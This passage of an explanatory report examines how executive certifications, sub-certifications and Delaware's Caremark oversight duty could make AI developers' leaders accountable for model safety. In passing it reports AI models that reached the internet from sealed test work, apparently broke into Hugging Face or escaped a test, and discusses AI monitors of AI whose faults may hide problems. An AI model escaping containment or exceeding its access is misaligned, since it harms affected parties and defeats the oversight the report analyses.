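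EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and governance staff, surveyed 102 public companies for *Corporate governance in focus*. A summary, *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (2026), reports that 92% of the companies use sub-certifications every quarter and 84% collect them from more than 11 employees. In an earlier survey by the Society (2018), 19% of companies collected 50 or more. These surveys don't show how often a form revealed a problem, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

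There is good reason to think some do. Bad news in a large company often has to pass through several managers, and each may drop it. If it has to pass through three managers and each passes on 80% of what they hear, only 51% reaches the top. A form that goes directly from the person who knows to the disclosure committee avoids two of those steps. With a form, a named person is also asked a question on a fixed date. At First American, security staff had known for months about a flaw that executives hadn't heard of. If staff had been asked to list unfixed flaws on a form, the executives might well have learned of it.

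The wording has to be specific for this to work. If a security manager and a tax manager sign the same sentence about the accuracy of the whole report, each is vouching mostly for things they know nothing about. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* advises companies to tailor each form to what the signer personally knows, and suggests that asking about particular facts or practices may be more useful than asking for general conclusions. Many companies apparently don't tailor their forms. In the 2018 survey, more than 48% used a single version for everyone.

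Sub-certification can also protect the executive without informing them. FindLaw warns that responsibility may lie "somewhere else", or that no one may know where it lies. If 40 managers sign a vague form and none lists an exception, the chief executive has 40 pieces of evidence of good faith but may know no more than before. Courts accept honest reliance on subordinates as a defense to fraud, so the signed forms help the executive even if they are worthless to investors.

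The effect of requiring lower-level employees to sign their own certifications, called sub-certifications, is uncertain. Lowe, Pope and Samuels, in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, note that lower-level managers often know about a fraud, but suggest that sub-certification may make employees less willing to report it. One plausible reason is that a manager who discovers a fraud after signing a clean form has to admit that the form was wrong. In an experiment, Vance (2010), in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, found that people who got on well with their manager worked harder to produce an accurate estimate, and that the effect of requiring a sub-certification depended on that relationship, so the same form could help in some departments but not others.

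### Does signing make people more honest?

Certification could also work more directly, if signing makes a person think about honesty. The best-known evidence for a version of this idea was fabricated.

*Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, PNAS, 2012) reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign at the top, before answering, than if they sign at the bottom. Two of its three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, and those who signed first apparently admitted to driving about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies began moving the signature line to the top of their forms.

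The same five researchers and two colleagues, Kristal and Whillans, later tried to repeat the result. In 2020 they reported five variations on the experiment with 4,559 participants and one direct repetition with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of them.

They also published the insurance data. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioral scientists, showed that the data could not be real. The distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, whereas most real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive much farther. PNAS retracted the paper the following month.

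The retraction of the 2012 paper does little to weaken the case for certification, because the paper was mainly about where a signature should go. Only one of its three experiments included people who signed nothing, so it offered little evidence either way on whether to ask for a signature at all.

In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues tested whether asking people to take an oath makes them more honest. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which players earned money, reported their income and paid tax on what they reported. Players could keep more by under-reporting. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of 21 oaths, chosen from proposals by 44 experts, or to no oath.

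Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised the share of tax that people paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one nearly halved evasion. The more successful oaths tended to refer specifically to reporting income honestly, while general appeals to ethics did less. The experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a regulator would be wise to test the wording of a certificate before requiring it.

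The players in the experiment were anonymous and the sums were small. An executive with a career and a share price to protect faces much stronger temptation. The experiment also measured honesty minutes after the oath, while a chief executive signs the same form every quarter for years, so the effect could easily wear off.

An older experiment by Ang and Cheng suggests another problem with repeated signing. In it, 103 graduate business students played managers whose pet projects were failing. Ending the project would help the company but hurt the manager. About half the students had to initial a short form accepting responsibility for the decision, while the rest just ticked a box (CPA Practice Advisor, 2016). Of those who initialed the form, 53% ended the project, compared with about 29% of the others (CPA Practice Advisor, 2013).

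The researchers then told participants that a year had passed and the project was still failing. Of the 15 people who had initialed the form and kept the project going the first time, 14 did so again. The group is very small, and stubborn participants might have continued without a form. Still, an executive who has signed one doubtful certificate has a reason to sign the next, since a correction would draw attention to the first.

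### Choosing not to know

In all these experiments, people were given the relevant facts. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested what happens when people can choose whether to learn them.

In the basic version, one player chose how much money they and another person would get. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Of the choosers, 74% took B.

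In another version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B but didn't know what the other person would get. Half the time the other person's payoffs were the same as before, and half the time they were reversed, so that A was better for both players. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only 38% of choosers took the generous option. Many people would apparently give up a dollar to avoid knowingly harming someone, but would rather not find out whether they need to.

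Dana and colleagues had only 32 choosers in that version, but the result has held up well. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons from similar experiments, with 6,531 participants. When people could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect others, 40% avoided the information, and generosity was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it automatically.

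Some of the 40% may have been lazy or confused. But Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who were told them without choosing. This fits the idea that some of those who stayed ignorant were looking for an excuse, which would leave a more generous group among those who sought the information. For a certification rule, this suggests sending the incident log to the signer automatically rather than relying on the signer to ask for it.

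Finding out the truth is harder for an executive than it was for anyone in these experiments. Zickfeld's players knew what they had earned, and Dana's could learn the truth with one free click. The chief executive of an AI developer may have to pay engineers to search millions of transcripts, without knowing whether there is anything to find. An experiment closer to certification would give people a large pile of records containing a few bad ones, charge them for each record they opened, and ask them to sign that the pile was clean. Some would sign an unqualified statement and others one that began "to my knowledge", and the researchers would count how many records each group opened.

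## Must directors and officers look for problems they have not been told about?

Directors and officers of Delaware companies don't have to search for wrongdoing, but they must try in good faith to have a reporting system through which they would learn of it, and they must respond to what it shows. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty. In principle, an executive who never suspected a particular incident could be liable under this duty, though not under the law of willful blindness. In practice this rarely happens, because courts hold people liable only if they knew they were neglecting their duties.

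Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated in Delaware. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas, so the law of those states governs their directors.

### Where the duty comes from

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court excused the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law without the board's knowledge. The court held that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Read broadly, the ruling allowed a board to remain uninformed as long as nobody told it about a problem.

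Chancellor William Allen, then the senior judge of Delaware's main business court, rejected the broad reading in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid roughly $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system the board considers adequate, but that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

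Allen thought Caremark's directors would very probably have won, and he approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little. The company had an internal audit plan, and in 1993 it began requiring branch managers to certify that they complied with its ethics program, an early form of sub-certification. A grand jury later alleged that payments to one Minneapolis doctor continued through 1993. Allen still regarded the company's systems as a good-faith attempt to stay informed.

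The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they weren't doing their duty.

That case shows that, under this rule, a reporting system can fail badly enough to bring a record fine without making the directors who approved it liable. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, including those of two men running a Ponzi scheme through a branch in Tennessee. At least one employee had suspected something in 2000. A federal regulator concluded that the bank's program against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". But AmSouth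 had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a committee to oversee suspicious activity. Shareholders sued the directors but conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and the court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

### Why bad faith is so hard to prove

Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause. Shareholders can still seek damages for a conscious failure of oversight, because the courts treat it as disloyalty, but they have to prove something worse than gross negligence, which Delaware judges already equate with recklessness.

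That puts the standard close to willful blindness. But a willfully blind signer thinks a particular incident is highly probable, while a director who breaches the duty of oversight knows they are neglecting their duty to stay informed and may have no particular incident in mind. Willful blindness didn't cover the invented chief executive who limited what her staff could pass upward and left before her successor signed a false certificate. She might have breached the duty of oversight, though, if she set those limits to keep herself and the board from learning about incidents. Her successor probably didn't breach it, since he inherited the system and saw nothing wrong with it.

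Procedural rules make these claims even harder to pursue. Directors and officers owe the duty to the company, so shareholders must sue on its behalf, in a derivative suit. The board normally decides whether the company sues. To sue without its approval, shareholders must allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders must do this before they can question witnesses.

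Allen defended the high bar by arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards while still encouraging them to do the job. That argument is convincing for outside directors, who meet a few times a year and depend on what managers tell them, but much less so for a full-time chief executive.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

Directors usually defeated oversight claims by pointing to a committee, a regular report or an outside auditor. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, couldn't point to any of these at board level for food safety.

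In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) had to assume that the shareholder's allegations were true. According to those allegations, federal inspectors saw condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons in 2009 and told Blue Bell's chief executive, Paul Kruse. The next year they saw dripping condensation again and found a spider near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014.

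None of this appears in the board's minutes. Samples from the Oklahoma plant tested positive on 20 January 2014 and again on 24 January, and the board met on 29 January without discussing them. The board received news about sanitation only once that year, in September, when an executive reported that an outside audit "went well". On 13 February 2015 Texas officials told the company that they had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. Directors first discussed listeria on 25 February, two days after Blue Bell began a recall. Three people died in the outbreak. The company eventually recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers.

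The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Chief Justice Leo Strine found this insufficient because the manuals and inspections informed the managers rather than the board, and managers at any company will mention operations at board meetings. He wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to have its own system for monitoring the company's central risks. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". If directors make no effort to learn about such a risk, a court can infer bad faith.

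The ruling let the case go forward, and the parties later settled for $60 million. Strine said the court was judging only whether the directors had tried to create a reporting system, not how well it worked. A committee that met every quarter and heard only good news might have been enough to protect them. The decision therefore gives boards a strong reason to create a reporting system but a much weaker reason to check that it brings them bad news.

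### Boeing before and after

Two shareholder suits against Boeing's leaders, decided by the same judge five years apart, show what a reporting system is worth in court.

The first case followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Judge Morgan Zurn let the oversight claim against the directors proceed. The board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, and mostly passed on favorable news. The directors first discussed the October 2018 crash together on an optional call more than three weeks later.

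The shareholders knew this because they had used their right to inspect company records and obtained hundreds of thousands of pages. Because the record was so full, the lack of any mention of safety in the minutes was good evidence that the board had not discussed it.

Zurn also relied on Boeing's public statements. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists in 2019 that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. On the facts alleged, those statements were false, and Zurn inferred from them that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Although Calhoun had not been required to certify anything, his inaccurate account of the board's oversight became evidence of bad faith. The same could happen to an AI executive who exaggerates how closely the board follows safety.

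JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets, but they didn't put the bolts back or record the removal. Regulators then identified 97 alleged violations, and shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court but sitting as a trial judge, dismissed the case on 14 August 2026.

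The board had changed in the meantime. Yim, Cohen and colleagues describe a safety committee of independent experts and a discussion of airplane safety at every board meeting in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The shareholders listed 95 pages of alleged red flags from the resulting reports. Zurn wrote that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and considered most of them signs that the system was working.

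Under her test, a warning counts only if directors saw it and it showed the need to act so clearly that ignoring it would imply they consciously disregarded their duty. It must also have concerned misconduct similar to whatever caused the harm. Ordinary business risks don't count, even if they affect safety.

One of the rejected warnings concerned attestations by factory workers. The board learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 about years of noncompliance with "stamping", in which workers certify that they have finished a manufacturing step and document the parts they removed and replaced. The missing bolts involved a failure of this kind of record-keeping. But managers had told the board what they were doing about stamping, and Zurn found that the company had been very attentive to the problem, even though its efforts had not brought meaningful improvement. The directors had known for years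 that these attestations were unreliable, but they had not acted in bad faith by letting managers keep working on the problem.

Zurn was sensibly cautious, because boards would want fewer candid reports if shareholders could turn every one into evidence of disloyalty. Polinsky and Shavell found much the same problem with mandatory disclosure. The drawback of her approach is that a board can hear about a serious problem year after year, respond without success, and face little risk of liability.

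### Which officers have to look

Directors depend on officers for information, so it matters whether officers also have a duty of oversight. Delaware judges had long assumed that officers owe the same duties as directors, but they had not directly applied the duty of oversight to an officer until a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's.

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas of responsibility, and must address red flags there or report them upward. An officer generally doesn't have to monitor a colleague's department, but can't dismiss credible information that the company is breaking the law because it concerns another department.

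The defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that his department ignored complaints about harassment, that employees feared retaliation for making them, and that he had harassed employees himself. Workers had filed coordinated complaints with the federal agency for employment discrimination and then walked out in 30 cities. They later filed more complaints and held a one-day strike in ten cities. Laster thought these facts supported an inference that Fairhurst knew about the problem and consciously ignored it.

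About five weeks after the shareholders' victory, the judge dismissed the whole suit, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. He found that the directors had responded to the warnings they received. That left them free to decide whether McDonald's should sue its officers, so the shareholders could not sue on the company's behalf. An officer's duty of oversight is therefore usually enforced only if the board is willing to enforce it.

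Bankruptcy removed that obstacle for Teligent, a drug company. The administrator of its bankruptcy plan took over its legal claims and could sue in the company's name without asking the old board. The administrator also did not have to allege specific facts about the board's impartiality, as shareholders would have had to.

Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes the September 2025 ruling. Teligent allegedly had no board committee for compliance with federal drug regulations and no rule requiring managers to report regulatory problems to the board. Managers did tell the board about some warning letters, but the court held that a system doesn't meet the minimum if managers decide whether and when to report. The claim that directors had ignored red flags failed, partly because the reporting was so poor that the directors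 may not have understood what the letters meant. Showing that a board was uninformed therefore makes it harder for shareholders to show that it ignored what it knew.

The court allowed the claims against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer to proceed because drug compliance was part of their jobs and they had allegedly kept known problems from the board. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose job did not include drug compliance.

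If courts treat AI developers the same way, the chief executive, the chief scientist and the head of security would have to pass on what they learn about dangerous models, but the finance chief usually would not. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign, so one of the two signers may have no duty to find out about models. It does not require a signature from the chief scientist, who would have the clearest duty to find out.

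### How often these claims get anywhere

Yim and colleagues write, without giving a percentage, that judges used to dismiss almost all oversight claims at the first stage but have let more through in recent years. A reliable percentage is hard to find, and the famous cases are a poor guide to it because lawyers write mostly about rulings that surprise them.

One of those surprises came in 2025, when a judge let a claim against the leaders of Regions Bank proceed. She accepted that a complaint from a former executive could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could add up to one. The directors had allegedly let an unlawful practice continue for a year and a half while the bank worked out how to replace the revenue. Although they had not ignored the problem, this looked like choosing profit over the law. Yim and colleagues contrast this ruling with the second Boeing decision, which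 they read as a return to the older, stricter approach to such claims, though they acknowledge that Boeing's facts were better for the directors.

A claim that survives a motion to dismiss may also still fail to win at trial. Yehonatan Shiman, in an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, thinks that a claim against Meta's leaders may have been the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial. Shareholders sought $8 billion, alleging that the directors and officers had let Facebook break a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. In 2019, the alleged violations led to a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance. The shareholders' trial began on 16 July 2025. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified, and the defendants later agreed to pay $190 million, a little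 over 2% of the amount sought.

The settlement left open how much inattention to a government order amounts to bad faith. Meta's directors had an order that spelled out what the company must do, which is about as clear a warning as a board can get.

### Is model safety central to an AI developer?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, and none seems to have done so since. Any account of how the duty applies to AI developers therefore relies on analogy.

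Anthropic resembles Blue Bell in that it sells little besides its models and depends on customers trusting them. A judge would very likely treat model safety as central to Anthropic's business and to OpenAI's. Alphabet is a harder case because most of its revenue comes from advertising, and its lawyers could argue that the safety of one model is an ordinary product risk. But Boeing also made many things besides the 737 MAX, and the argument would be hard to sustain if people had died.

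Blue Bell also had to follow food safety laws, and courts take oversight of legal compliance more seriously than oversight of business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses, because taking financial risks is part of a bank's business. Until recently an AI developer could have described most safety decisions as decisions about business risk too. That is harder under California's SB 53, because a developer can now break the law by skipping a test it promised in its own framework.

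Some of the anonymous employee safety reports that directors must receive under SB 53 could also be red flags under the approach in the Regions case. A director who receives a report of a model escaping from a test and does nothing is in a much worse position than one who never heard about it.

A claim that OpenAI's board had no oversight system at all would probably fail, because under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the company has a safety committee that can halt a model's release. A claim that directors ignored red flags would need proof that they saw the observations of late May or the alert of 27 June, and the published accounts suggest that even senior managers missed their significance. An officer could be liable for understanding the alerts and keeping quiet, but not for honestly misjudging them.

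OpenAI's directors have had a warning about a specific kind of misconduct since 20 July, when the company concluded that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face. If they make no serious effort to prevent a repeat and something similar happens, Zurn's requirement that the warning resemble the harm would be easy to meet. Incidents at Anthropic and Meta have given their boards similar warnings.

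### When a model does the monitoring

AI developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so a board may depend on a model to report problems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this doesn't change the legal standard. Directors are still liable only if they act in bad faith, and a board can't consciously disregard a warning that its software never gave it. He thinks the evidence would change, however, with directors showing good faith through records of how the company validated its monitoring, how often it reviewed the results and who received the alerts.

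Matera's most useful idea is that signs of failing monitoring can themselves be red flags. A fall in alerts, or an outside complaint about something the monitor never caught, might mean that the monitor is missing things. He wrote in March 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed faults that could weaken monitoring. If directors at any of these companies know about such a fault and keep relying on the monitor without asking whether the fault has been fixed, they are closer to bad faith than directors who received no alerts.

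Shiman's September 2026 essay, "How Caremark Has Become Oversized", is more critical of the doctrine. There is a reasonable case for that view. The duty began as a narrow exception for boards that did nothing, and plaintiffs now use it after almost any corporate disaster, leaving a judge to decide in hindsight which of hundreds of warnings mattered. Treating a drop in a monitor's alerts as a warning would add another. But the second Boeing ruling, issued less than three weeks before the essay, suggests that judges can limit this growth. Matera's position is also narrower than it may seem, because directors would need to know that the monitor was failing.

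### What a board would need before an officer signs

The gaps that Strine identified at Blue Bell have fairly direct equivalents at an AI developer. The right-hand column shows what the developer's board would need for an officer's safety statement to be based on more than the officer's own impression. These measures go further than Delaware law strictly requires.

| What Blue Bell's board allegedly lacked | What an AI developer's board would need |
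|---|---|
| A committee for food safety | A committee for model safety that covers internal deployment as well as released products |
| A rule requiring managers to report | A list of events that managers must report by a fixed deadline, even if they consider them minor |
| A regular date for reviewing the risks | A review shortly before each statement goes out |
| The warnings that managers had received | Security alerts, employees' safety reports and incidents at outside testing partners |
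| Bad news as well as good | Failed and skipped tests, and any period when monitoring was off |
| Evidence of regular discussion | Minutes that record what directors asked and what they were told |

The second row would probably have made the most difference in 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue, which kept the alert from the board. The alert would have reached the board despite that advice if a rule had sent the safety committee every case of a model reaching the internet from sealed work. Teligent's case supports such a rule, since the court objected to letting managers decide what to report to the board.

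None of this would have helped at Anthropic before July, because a committee can hear only about problems that somebody has found. The board would also have needed to know how much of the record staff had searched, and Delaware law does not require directors to ask. The business judgment rule would probably protect a director who learned that nobody read most of the transcripts and decided that this was acceptable.

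The board committees promised in the White House accord would make it harder to accuse directors of having no system for detecting problems. But directors would also receive more warnings, which they could later be accused of ignoring.

### Who gains from a lawsuit

Even a successful claim does little for people outside the company. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, so Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI's directors for breaching it, and neither could a regulator who received a false certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the business affects, but Delaware's statute gives those people no right to sue if directors fail to do so.

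Money recovered in a derivative suit normally goes to the company. Boeing had about 590 million shares, so its $237.5 million settlement was worth around 40 cents a share before lawyers' fees, and the directors' insurers paid it. An individual director therefore mostly risks embarrassment and years of litigation. If an incident costs the company nothing, shareholders have no loss to recover, even though an agency would want to hear about a near miss.

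Shareholders may also find it harder to gather evidence, because Delaware narrowed their right to inspect company records in March 2025. They can still ask for board minutes and for materials that directors received in connection with a decision, but they usually can't get emails unless the formal records are missing or they can show a compelling need. This hurts a claim that directors ignored a warning more than a claim that the board had no system. The warning may have arrived by email, whereas minutes with no mention of safety are still good evidence that there was no system.

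The change gives a company some reason to keep awkward facts out of the papers it sends to directors. It also makes a formal certificate more valuable to shareholders than an informal assurance. If the board votes to release a model after reading an officer's signed statement about its safety, the statement is part of the record shareholders can still ask to see.

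## Which other certification rules make ignorance costly for the signer?

An executive who never asked what was going wrong is fairly safe under Sarbanes-Oxley and Delaware's duty of oversight. Some other fields have stricter rules. New York requires banks and insurers to base their cybersecurity certificates on documents, and British regulators can fine a senior banker who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. US courts can convict the head of a food company over contamination the executive knew nothing about. All of these rules have led to penalties, but seldom against an individual who was merely uninformed.

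### New York's cybersecurity certificate

Since 2018, companies licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services have had to certify each year that they follow its cybersecurity rule. The same department will administer the RAISE Act.

The original form began "to the best of" the signer's knowledge, and one senior officer could sign it. But according to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company could not certify compliance if it had discovered any shortfall during the year, however minor and however quickly it had fixed the problem. A company that found one had to either file a false certificate or file nothing, which also broke the rule, so companies had an incentive not to look very hard.

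The department changed this in 2023. A company now certifies that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year, and the rule's wording contains no knowledge qualifier. A company that did not materially comply instead files an acknowledgment of noncompliance, which lists every section it failed to meet, describes how serious each failure was, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are finished. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever document the company files.

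A certificate must be based on data and documents sufficient to determine accurately whether the company complied. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agents, adds that the company must keep the documents for five years. An executive who signs without any such documents breaks the rule even if the company's security is excellent.

The department does not have to show that a signer knew a certificate was wrong. In its best-known case, the chief compliance officer of Robinhood Crypto, a trading platform, certified compliance for 2019. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine* describes the filing as erroneous, not dishonest. The platform had relied entirely on its parent company's cybersecurity program, which the department thought did not fit the platform's risks. The department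 treated the certificate as improper because the program fell short.

Robinhood Crypto agreed in August 2022 to pay $30 million and hire an outside consultant for 18 months, without admitting the allegations. The company could not use insurance to cover the penalty, according to Insurance Journal's *Robinhood Crypto to Pay New York $30M for Cybersecurity, Anti-Laundering Violations* (2022). But the certificate was only one of several violations, and the anti-money-laundering failures were probably more important, so the $30 million does not show what the penalty for a false certificate alone would be.

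In two later cases, the department also concluded after email break-ins that companies' certificates had been improper. EyeMed, which administers vision insurance, paid $4.5 million in October 2022, and the dental insurer Healthplex paid $2 million in August 2025. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* warns that a signer could be personally liable for a false certification, but the companies have paid the penalties in the well-known cases. Ignorance can still reduce a penalty, because the department considers good faith and whether a violation was deliberate.

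These cases mostly concern certificates filed under the old rule, so they don't show how the department treats companies that admit a failure. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that disclosed weak controls fared worse than those that kept quiet about theirs. If New York also punishes companies for admitting failures, executives will again have a reason not to look for them.

### What Mark Zuckerberg certifies

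The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is probably the closest existing model for a certificate signed by the head of an AI developer. It names the chief executive of a large technology company and requires him to certify a program meant to protect the public, rather than the company's financial statements.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers of Facebook, now Meta, to certify every quarter that the company has a privacy program that meets the order's requirements in all material respects. They must also certify that the company "is not aware of any material noncompliance" that it has not corrected or disclosed. A similar annual certificate covers the whole order.

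The second statement is limited to what the company knows, which is broader than what Zuckerberg knows. But the Facebook order requires him to rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, statements signed by knowledgeable staff, and summaries of privacy reviews and reported incidents. Relying on these sources protects him even if the summaries leave out a problem, because he can still sign in good faith and has no duty to investigate further. New York, by contrast, requires enough evidence to establish the fact.

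The FTC warned when it announced the order that a false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to individual civil and criminal penalties. Zuckerberg might dispute that, since he signs under the order on the company's behalf and "solely in his official capacity".

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) called the certification "laudable, but limited". He pointed out that a finance chief certifies accounts against an outside standard, while Zuckerberg certifies mostly that Facebook has completed procedures whose content Facebook decides. An officer who certified that an AI developer had followed its own frontier AI framework would be in much the same position as Zuckerberg.

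Chopra also described an older duty that doesn't depend on a certificate. Officers of a company under an FTC order must take "all reasonable steps" to make the company comply. He quoted a court that said a weaker duty would put "a premium on ignorance". If the FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies ends in orders, their executives would owe this duty.

The order's other provisions do more to expose problems. An outside assessor, approved by the FTC, reviews the privacy program every two years and may not rely primarily on management's attestations. The assessor also meets directors every quarter without managers present. These rules respond to experience under an earlier order, when PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy practices while the violations took place. The company must also keep, for five years, any document that contradicts or calls into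 question its compliance. This requirement lasts twenty years. An executive who claims ignorance therefore has to explain why such a document never reached the summaries.

The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported in July 2021 that the foundations of a privacy program were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". In May 2023 the FTC cited that report in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* and alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy program. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until an assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps.

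The heavily redacted public version contains no accusation that Zuckerberg made a false certification, possibly because of the timing. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to 22 April 2021, but certification began only after the order had been in force for a year, so the first certificate was probably not due until November 2021. The report therefore doesn't show that anything Zuckerberg signed was untrue.

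Meta (2024) replied that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement of the privacy program, and it disputes the FTC's power to reopen the order. In May 2025 a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether the FTC has that power, as Perlman (2025) reported in *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists Meta's separate constitutional challenge as on hold since June 2025, and the parties were still disputing who could act on Protiviti's first report five years after it was issued.

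### Insiders and false cybersecurity scores

New York's rule and the Facebook order rely mostly on regulators and assessors to discover false certificates. The False Claims Act also pays insiders to reveal them. Someone who knows of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports a record 1,297 such suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

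Cybersecurity is a small part of this. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million that year, less than 1% of the $6.8 billion the government recovered under the Act.

Many of the cases concern self-assessment. A defense contractor that handles sensitive information checks its systems against 110 security requirements and enters a score, from −203 to 110, in a government database. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 its consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025.

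MORSECORP had paid for a proper check, which showed that its score was false, and then left the score in place. The government does not always need such clear proof of knowledge, because the False Claims Act also treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge.

Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 in September 2025 to settle a False Claims Act cybersecurity case (Constantine Cannon, *And Yet Another Whistleblower-Originated False Claims Act Cybersecurity Fraud Settlement*, 2025). The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not match the systems its researchers used. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case and received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement.

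At least four of the 2025 settlements began with insiders. Besides MORSECORP and Georgia Tech, they involved the defense company Raytheon ($8.4 million) and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines ($9.8 million). Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements that year and describes whistleblower suits as their main basis. It also notes that the government doesn't need to show that anyone broke into a contractor's systems. A similar rule for AI could let the government act on a false assurance about safety tests before a model hurt anyone.

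In another case, the aircraft-engine contractor Aero Turbine and its private equity owner reported their own violations and settled for $1.75 million. In June 2026 the defense contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims about its cybersecurity obligations to the Navy. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Navy, the Army and the agency that manages defense contracts helped with the case.

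Rewards can work even if each employee is unlikely to come forward. If ten people know that a certificate is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

If only two people know, the chance falls to about 10%, and if nobody knows, it is zero. Rewards would therefore have done nothing at Anthropic before July 2026, but they might have helped at OpenAI, where some staff had seen warning signs. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers but doesn't give them a share of any penalty.

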